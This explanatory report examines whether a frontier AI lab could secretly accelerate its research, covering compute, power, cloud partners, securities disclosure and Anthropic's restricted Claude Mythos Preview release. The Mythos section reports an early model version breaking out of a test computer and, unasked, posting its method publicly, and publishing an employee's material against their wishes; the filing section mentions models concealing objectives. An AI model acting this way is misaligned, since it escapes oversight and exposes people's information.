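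In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI questioned whether AI research could advance rapidly through thinking alone. Experimental compute and the number of researchers had grown together for years, so past progress does not show what additional researchers would have achieved with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, around $5 billion of it on research and development, and that most of the research compute did not go into the final training runs of models it released. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view, since OpenAI presumably buys so many experiments because they are hard to replace.

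Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, σ was about 2.6, high enough for an explosion. When they measured compute by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the largest models of the day, σ was about zero. Four companies over ten years make a small sample, and the statistics cannot show which measure is right.

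That choice is central to the debate. If small experiments are a good guide to how large models will behave, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them every month. But if experiments have to be near full scale, they need more compute as models grow, and even cleverer researchers end up waiting for chips. Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) called for direct tests in which a company would vary its research teams' compute and measure how much their progress changes.

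Davidson's point about picking better experiments matters even if σ is low. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI systems chose experiments so well that each chip yielded twice as much research. That would help a company with a fixed stock of chips far more than the 37% it would gain by dropping its customers. It would also raise the limit in the table, from 2 times to 4 times in the strictest row, where σ is 0.5.

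However, some effects may appear only in models so large that studying them takes a lot of compute, and choosing experiments more skillfully would not get around that. Better choices would weaken the most pessimistic view of compute, but they would leave open the question about full-scale experiments.

### Power

A company can't quickly add much electricity for its chips. Parekh describes a projection in which Anthropic goes from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. Microsoft's entire Azure cloud ran at about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2023. A surge on the existing chips would need no more power than these sites already draw, so the utility would see no unusual demand.

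Growth depends on capacity that is still being built. In October 2026 Hut 8, a bitcoin miner turned data centre developer, started work on a Louisiana campus that will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute for Anthropic. The chips are due to start running in the second quarter of 2027. Anthropic has turned to several former miners because they hold rights to grid power, often at old industrial sites. It also plans to use gas-fired generators at some sites. Some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, with no cap on fuel costs, and it has guaranteed up to $500 million of one supplier's power purchases.

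The price of electricity is hardly an obstacle. An energy analyst cited by Parekh estimated that the most advanced AI companies could pay more than $12,000 per megawatt-hour and still earn a return, against a typical wholesale price of about $50. Grid connections are scarce, though data centres may get one sooner by agreeing to switch off for a few peak hours a year. Even so, Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it.

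Because of this lead time, a company that began to surge in late 2026 could not get much extra power by 2027, whatever its AI systems invented. But it would already have ordered the capacity due that year, and would not have to ask a utility for more until it wanted to grow beyond that. The projected rise to 9.5 gigawatts would go ahead as planned if the builders delivered on time, though in late October Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

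## Clouds, chip makers and shareholders: what outsiders can see of a lab's unreleased work

A company with enough money, chips and power for a surge may still have to run it on another company's machines. Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute, and several of its suppliers own shares in it, buy its models and build competing ones. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. Such outsiders could notice a surge well before the public, but each would see a different part of it. Some partners have a contractual right to use a developer's models, and others get early access to a particular model. Cloud providers can observe the machines they rent out, and chip makers know what a developer has ordered.

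### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and methods

Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by October 2025, when the two companies rewrote their agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new terms, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and kept extensive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (Microsoft, 2025).

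Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032 and cover models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI.

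Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research cover models "intended for internal deployment or research only", so while those rights last, OpenAI cannot keep a model from Microsoft just by not releasing it. But a verified declaration of AGI would end the research rights, perhaps just when a surge had put OpenAI's internal models far ahead of its public ones. Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights and architecture of other models until 2032. On a plain reading of these terms, OpenAI could gain by keeping its best models internal and then declaring AGI.

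Under the earlier terms, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. The panel makes that harder. It also means that OpenAI would have to show outside experts evidence of its progress before it could cut Microsoft off.

The companies changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) explained that its licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a capped share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", whereas under the October terms those payments would have ended with AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that in February the companies had called the AGI clause unchanged. He concluded that the clause no longer applied, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed.

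That is clearly right about the payments. But Microsoft's April announcement did not mention the research rights or the expert panel, so reaching AGI might still end the company's access to internal models.

Microsoft uses the intellectual property it has licensed from OpenAI. On an earnings call in the spring of 2026, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and lower their cost, according to Microsoft's transcript. It is less clear how much Microsoft knows about OpenAI's newest internal models, because neither announcement specified how soon OpenAI must hand over a new model or method.

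Microsoft has good reason to ask about OpenAI's unreleased work. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes its move into building its own frontier models. The October terms cap the computing power Microsoft can use if it builds AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declares AGI, but the cap is far above what leading models needed at the time. With this freedom and its enormous compute, Microsoft would be unusually well placed to match a surge at OpenAI. As a large shareholder, it would also profit from OpenAI's lead, so it might see little reason to tell anyone else about the surge.

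### Anthropic's suppliers, who are also its rivals

Anthropic has no single partner in the position Microsoft holds at OpenAI. It has promised minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that run until 2033 or 2036. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. All three companies also own shares in Anthropic and buy its models. Google and Microsoft build competing models, as does SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic through its subsidiary SpaceXAI. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an article in The Register that lists this reliance on competitors among Anthropic's main problems. Amazon also plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

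Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic give them less insight into its unreleased work than the size of those stakes might suggest. Both hold non-voting stock, with ownership caps of 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon that each can waive. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon may provide another $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. These conditions give both companies a reason to follow Anthropic's sales and capacity closely. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's unreleased models, but the financing terms Zinner describes include no such licence for Google or Amazon.

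They would also make it more expensive for Anthropic to stop selling during a surge, because Google could hold back money as revenue fell. Google would also know before other investors why Anthropic had missed the targets.

Early access shows a partner what a model can do. The cybersecurity companies that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could test it on their own work months before any general sale. But a partner that uses a model through the developer's servers gets its outputs, not its weights, and a confidentiality agreement can bar the partner from sharing what it learns. The developer decides which model to share, so early access to one system may reveal nothing about a better one.

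A cloud provider has a less selective view because it runs the building, the network and usually the machines. It can measure how much power the chips draw, how busy they are and how much data moves between them. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls with the working day. A provider might therefore notice if Anthropic moved a large block of chips from customers to training.

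A cloud provider would find it harder to spot AI systems doing research. A copy of Claude designing an experiment does much the same kind of computation as a copy answering a customer. The main difference is that answers to customers leave the data centre, so research might show up as busy chips with little outgoing traffic. Anthropic also divides its work among several suppliers, and none of them would see all of it.

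Developers can hide weights and code by encrypting them in storage and as they travel between machines, but ordinary chips must decrypt data to compute with it, so whoever controls the hardware may be able to read it. Confidential computing, a set of security features in newer chips, reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected area. It doesn't conceal power use, and it may not conceal the timing or volume of network traffic. Contracts can also forbid a provider from inspecting a customer's data, and a provider caught doing so would put the rest of its cloud business at risk.

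Anthropic is reducing its exposure to rival cloud providers. In October, Forlini reported Anthropic's plans to set up its own data centres. The company's filings describe Anthropic Direct, a programme to lease chips and run them in dedicated facilities. The owners of those buildings will still know how much power Anthropic uses, but rivals will operate fewer of its machines.

Chip makers learn about a developer's plans earliest, since orders come long before delivery. Anthropic has already committed to buying capacity on Google's own chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. An order shows how much compute a developer wants, when, and which kind of chip it prefers. Companies that help design a custom chip learn somewhat more, because they need to know what kinds of calculation it will run. None of this would reveal a surge that came only from better software on chips already installed.

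### How SpaceX's prospectus exposed its customer

Suppliers that sell shares to the public have to describe their business, which can include describing a customer's. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), from Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that tracks company filings, compares what the two companies disclosed about their compute contracts as both prepared to go public. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* gives the terms in the first public version of SpaceX's S-1, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly price to Business Insider.

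| Date in 2026 | Source | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | It would use all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. It gave no price. |
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | The deal covered about 325,000 chips at two sites. After three months, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. |
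| 4 August | SpaceX's second-quarter report | An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of revenue. |
| 22 October | SpaceX's third-quarter report | Customer B supplied 34.5% of revenue, or about $5.03 billion. |
| 26 October | Anthropic's registration statement | It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Neither side could give notice before January 2027. |

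Anthropic announced the deal without a price, and SpaceX revealed the price two weeks later. The companies then amended their contracts, and the new price did not become public until Anthropic disclosed it in October. In the meantime, SpaceX's reports showed that a customer identified only as Customer B was growing very quickly. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. If SpaceX supplied nearly all of it, about half of Anthropic's spending on compute was going to a direct rival.

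SpaceX also had some choice about what to reveal. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts themselves. SpaceX answered that its business did not depend heavily on them, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models. It also removed a figure for the cost of building its data centres that had appeared in an earlier draft of its IPO filing, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*.

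SpaceX's answer to the regulator points to another risk for Anthropic. From early 2027, a rival that suspected a surge could take back a large part of Anthropic's chips within 90 days, even if it had learned nothing about Anthropic's methods.

US accounting rules help explain why the customer is anonymous. A company has to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Microsoft's quarterly report showed $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of its total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

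*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but only four were named in both sides' filings. Suppliers for which Anthropic's contract was worth 39% or more of annual revenue all named it somewhere in their 2026 filings. Anthropic's business is a much smaller share of revenue for the largest clouds. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft did not name it, though Alphabet mentioned a large cloud commitment from "a private company".

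Amazon did name Anthropic, although their supply contract is worth only about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue a year. It valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A sudden increase in the reported value of a shareholder's stake could in principle reveal a surge, but these valuations are too imprecise for that in practice. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day.

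### What Anthropic told investors about AI-written code

Outsiders learned more about Anthropic's research from its own filing than from any supplier's. The company submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the public version appeared almost five months later.

Anthropic had already volunteered some of the most striking facts. In June it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered that publication and its call for a way to pause AI development worldwide and verify the pause. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from the filing that Claude's share of the code had reached 90% by October.

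Those numbers overstate how much the research sped up. METR estimated that it was going only about twice as fast as a year earlier. AI can write a lot of code that adds little to the next model. Investors who read only the filing could learn that Claude was doing most of the coding, but they could not tell from the code figures alone how close the company was to a surge.

Anthropic was more direct about the risks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it gave them about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, and wrote that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around some of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models behaved badly in internal use, they could undermine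 that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they were aligned with human intentions.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger. In his reading, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He also noted that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, though it would host outside evaluators inside the company.

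Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list doesn't show which dangers managers consider likely. Their statements about what has already happened, such as the share of code Claude writes, are better evidence because investors can sue over false ones.

### What a listed company has to disclose

US law gives shareholders regular information but no right to know everything important. A listed company must publish annual and quarterly reports that describe the main risks to its business and any trends that managers know about and reasonably expect to affect its results. It must also report certain events within four business days, including a change of chief executive or a major contract outside its ordinary business, but a research breakthrough is not one of the listed events.

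The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids companies to make false statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead investors by leaving out a material fact.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can sue under this rule over an omission only if it makes something the company has said misleading. Moab, an investor, had argued that Macquarie broke the rule by failing to discuss in its reports how an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened a subsidiary that stored heavy fuel oil.

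This freedom has limits. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving required information out of its reports. The law is stricter when a company sells new shares, because buyers can sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required it to include, even if it said nothing misleading. Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list its shares, tells companies to publish material news promptly. But it lets them wait if they can keep the news confidential and early publication would harm a legitimate business aim.

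Insiders who know an important secret may not trade on it. The classic case began in 1963, when Texas Gulf Sulphur found a rich ore deposit in Ontario. The company kept the find quiet for about five months while it bought the surrounding land, and several insiders bought its shares during that time. In 1968 a US federal appeals court ruled that the insiders should have either disclosed the find or not traded, but it accepted that the company had a good business reason for its silence.

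Suppose that a listed developer in Anthropic's position found, soon after selling shares, that its research was moving ten times faster than the field's usual pace. It would probably not have to announce this at once. Managers and researchers who knew would have to stop trading its shares, and the company could not safely sell more without disclosing the surge. Anthropic's existing cash would let it put off another sale for a couple of years. A long trading ban might alert its staff, since thousands of employees would wonder why they could not sell.

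The next quarterly or annual report would be harder to manage. Anthropic has told investors that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If it repeated that warning after crossing the threshold, it would be describing something that had already happened as a mere possibility. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2023 that investors could sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of its users' data as a risk when such misuse had already occurred.

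Anthropic would therefore have to change its wording, but it could probably do so in a sentence or two and leave out the details of its methods and models. It would also have some time, because a newly listed company has up to 45 days after a quarter ends to publish a quarterly report, and up to 90 days after its financial year ends to publish an annual one. A surge that began at the start of a quarter could go unreported for four and a half months, or for about six if the next report was the annual one. At ten times the usual pace, the company would make about four to five years of ordinary progress in that time.

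A developer that had never discussed self-improvement with investors would have fewer statements to correct, so the half-truth rule would put less pressure on it than on Anthropic. Managers at a company as large as Alphabet or Microsoft could also argue for longer that a research gain was not yet material to the whole business. Most private developers publish no periodic reports. The law still bars them from misleading the investors who buy their shares, but those investors can agree to keep what they learn confidential.

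## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability jump shown only to selected partners

Anthropic was still a private company in the spring of 2026, so no securities rule required it to tell the public about its best model. Its handling of Claude Mythos Preview left an unusually full record of a large capability jump inside one company. Anthropic kept the model secret, kept it in-house and stayed ahead of its rivals for different lengths of time.

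### From internal use to general sale

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very strong. For the first time, it delayed internal use for 24 hours while staff checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Staff then received an early version on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. At about the same time, Anthropic issued a regular risk report that discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy required the report to cover an internal model only if the company judged that the model added significant risk, so readers could not have learned from the report that a much stronger system was already in use.

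The public found out by accident 30 days later. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of the model in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft blog post that called it Claude Mythos. Anthropic then confirmed that the model was "a step change" and that some customers were already trying it. The same files described an invitation-only retreat for chief executives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*).

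Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to offer the model for general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

Partners could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic monitored their use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because security teams have to handle dangerous material. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners could also use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research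 Preview)* (2026) dates Amazon's offer to the same day. Google and Microsoft could therefore try a rival's best system on their own software.

A few members of a private online forum gained access to the model without permission on the day it was announced and were still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, added on 23 April that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. They reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. This kind of access does not include the model's weights.

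In late May Anthropic was still withholding the model from general sale because, it said, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 2 June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and repeated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) that nobody had yet developed such safeguards. One week later it put Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class available to the public, on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Customers who read the 2 June statement would have had little reason to expect a release so soon.

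Fable 5 had a second version, Claude Mythos 5, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous content (AWS, 2026). Only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use it. The US government then interrupted the wider release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, two weeks after the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models.

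In October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the original partners into it. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before anyone could buy a model of the same class.

### What it could do that public models could not

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic reported large gains in coding, reasoning and research. Its cybersecurity skills were the main reason for the restricted release. One test had 1,507 tasks. In each, Anthropic gave models a description of a known flaw in real software and asked them to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks, and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on sale in February, succeeded on 67%.

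The difference was larger for exploits, or code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had earlier built Firefox exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test, Anthropic gave its models 50 groups of Firefox crashes and ran 250 trials with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful bugs and could use four different ones to run its own code, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

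The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take human experts about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

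By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in real software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview tended to overrate what it found. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

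These totals make the model's advantage in finding flaws look clearer than it was. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and noted that Anthropic's credits had paid for a lot of extra searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already scanned curl with several AI tools. Epoch AI was much more confident about the model's advantage in exploits. It combined about fifteen security tests into one index and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

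The system card also contains evidence on whether AI caused this jump. Anthropic found that its models' pace of improvement across many tests had risen by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it drew the line between the old trend and the new one. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could trace came from human research done with little help from AI. Staff surveyed estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic judged that this would less than double its overall research pace, partly because testing ideas still takes compute, and thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

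That conclusion rests on staff interviews and an estimate of how much research speeds up when work gets faster, and Anthropic was less confident in it than it had been for any earlier model. Outsiders could not check the main evidence because Anthropic would not describe the research advances publicly. If Anthropic was right, people produced this jump rather than the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. The case is therefore better evidence of how a lead spreads than of how quickly one could grow once AI does most of the research.

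### How quickly others caught up

OpenAI released a close competitor, GPT-5.5, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Comparing the two models is confusing because AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, first an early version and later the stronger one that Project Glasswing's partners had. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the stronger version. The second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on industrial control systems.

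| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Did not solve it |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview in completed attacks within nine weeks of Anthropic's staff first receiving that version. It did not match the version that partners were using. With ten attempts per model, a difference of three successes could be luck, but Epoch AI found the same gap across many more tests. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend, which leaves Mythos Preview roughly four months ahead of GPT-5.5 at the usual rate of progress. This difference did not show up on several common tests because both models scored close to the maximum. People who said in the spring that OpenAI had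 caught up were often right about the early version.

Open-weight models were further behind, and how far depended on the test. On general ability, Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, judged in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on standard tests, though it was somewhat brittle. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement.

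Standard tests can overstate the ability of a model whose developer has trained it on similar questions. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between two Claude models that Anthropic released after Opus 4.6. But when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own software test, which GLM-5.2 could not have been trained on, the model scored well below Opus 4.6.

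The gap was clearer on security tests. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the closed frontier, since GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, depending on the test. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had initial access, which is almost exactly how AISI had described Mythos Preview three months before. But according to the news site The Decoder, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit in 41 tasks, while leading US models produced 20.

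In June, the security newsletter writer Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models were closing the gap and had made the dispute about Anthropic's restrictions irrelevant. The July tests support Uren on attacks against weak networks, but not on building exploits, where Mythos Preview had made its clearest advance. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. That would fit, because Anthropic sold Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block security answers, so rivals could collect its answers on ordinary work more easily.

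If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from April. It could take longer, because AISI measured the lag for models that had matched Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Mythos Preview was well above the trend. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

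### What a company that wanted silence could learn from it

The case can support the view that a surge would soon spread beyond one company. News of Mythos Preview leaked after 30 days because of a careless setting, and unauthorized users had access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the restrictions. OpenAI did not need a leak to produce GPT-5.5. Given how long training takes, it had almost certainly started work on that model before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, so secrecy would not have protected Anthropic from a rival that was already close behind.

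The model also published things it should not have. Anthropic challenged an early version to break out of a restricted test computer and send a message to the researcher. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another time, an early version put code-related material it was preparing for an employee on a public web page, against that person's wishes. The test computer had no access to the model's weights, and Anthropic reported no cases this severe with the final version. But a company in a surge would have many copies of a new model working on its most valuable secrets, and one reckless post might reveal the surge.

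The same facts also support the view that a surge could stay confined to one company, because Anthropic never tried to keep Mythos Preview secret for long. The most revealing file in the data store was a draft of its own announcement, which a company planning to stay silent would have no reason to write. The strangers got in through a vendor's environment, and a company that shared the model with nobody could close off most such routes. A large workforce and some early customers could use the model for 30 days, yet the news came from a misconfigured website rather than from any of them.

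Anthropic protected the research behind the jump. It told outside reviewers more than it told the public, and rivals learned from the announcement that a large advance was possible, but not how to make it. Anthropic also chose how much others knew about the model's strength. Until AISI tested the partners' version, anyone relying on AISI's published results would have underestimated what some companies were already using.

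A company that wanted complete silence would have to give up the bug reports, outside tests and early customers that Anthropic gained by sharing the model. It would also have to stay silent much longer than the 30 days Anthropic managed, since a surge might take a year or two.

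## The unreleased models of autumn 2026: would a lab stop selling its best work?

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI began showing the public what their unreleased models could do. In August, an Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of those zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to settle the hypothesis.

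In September, OpenAI announced a breakthrough on the equations that govern fluid flow. On 6 October it published 722 further manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an internal model that had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy, and that it was working to release the internal model responsibly.

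On 15 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude. Because the company was about to make its stock market debut, he asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce the proof. He made it public on 20 November, a day after the debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

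Four days later the news site Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

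Both companies were still selling models. OpenAI launched *GPT-6 Astra* in September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to all paying users. In November it followed with a new flagship, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Yet Mills's sources said each company had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale.

Some of this gap is routine. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which only 67 of the 630 human contestants won, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Willison quoted Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who said the company planned to release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months.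 GPT-5 went on sale in August without that ability. Wei described the Olympiad model as a research model, so OpenAI may not have had a product to sell.

The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models lasted through most of 2026. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare the two day by day from late February to late September. The internal models led by about five points on average on an index that combines many tests. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so it leaves out any earlier period when only a few researchers had access.

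### What researchers had expected

Many AI researchers had foreseen such a gap. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics.

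Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about research-capable models, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on what the government did. Respondents generally used "internal" to mean that the public could not buy the system, though a government agency might still have access. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of 25 made the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced systems for themselves.

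These numbers are only a rough guide because the people who agreed to talk were not a random sample, Claude sorted the transcripts into the three groups, and the interviews took place a year before the events of autumn 2026. The reasons the researchers gave are more useful than the totals, and Field and colleagues counted how many interviews each reason came up in.

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
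|---|---|---|
| A release would help competitors | Keeping it internal | 12 |
| Compute is scarce, and research needs it | Keeping it internal | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Keeping it internal | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| The government would step in | Release | 7 |
| Some companies value openness or depend on sales | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers would find valuable uses | Release | 4 |
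| The knowledge would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

### Why a lab would hold its best models back

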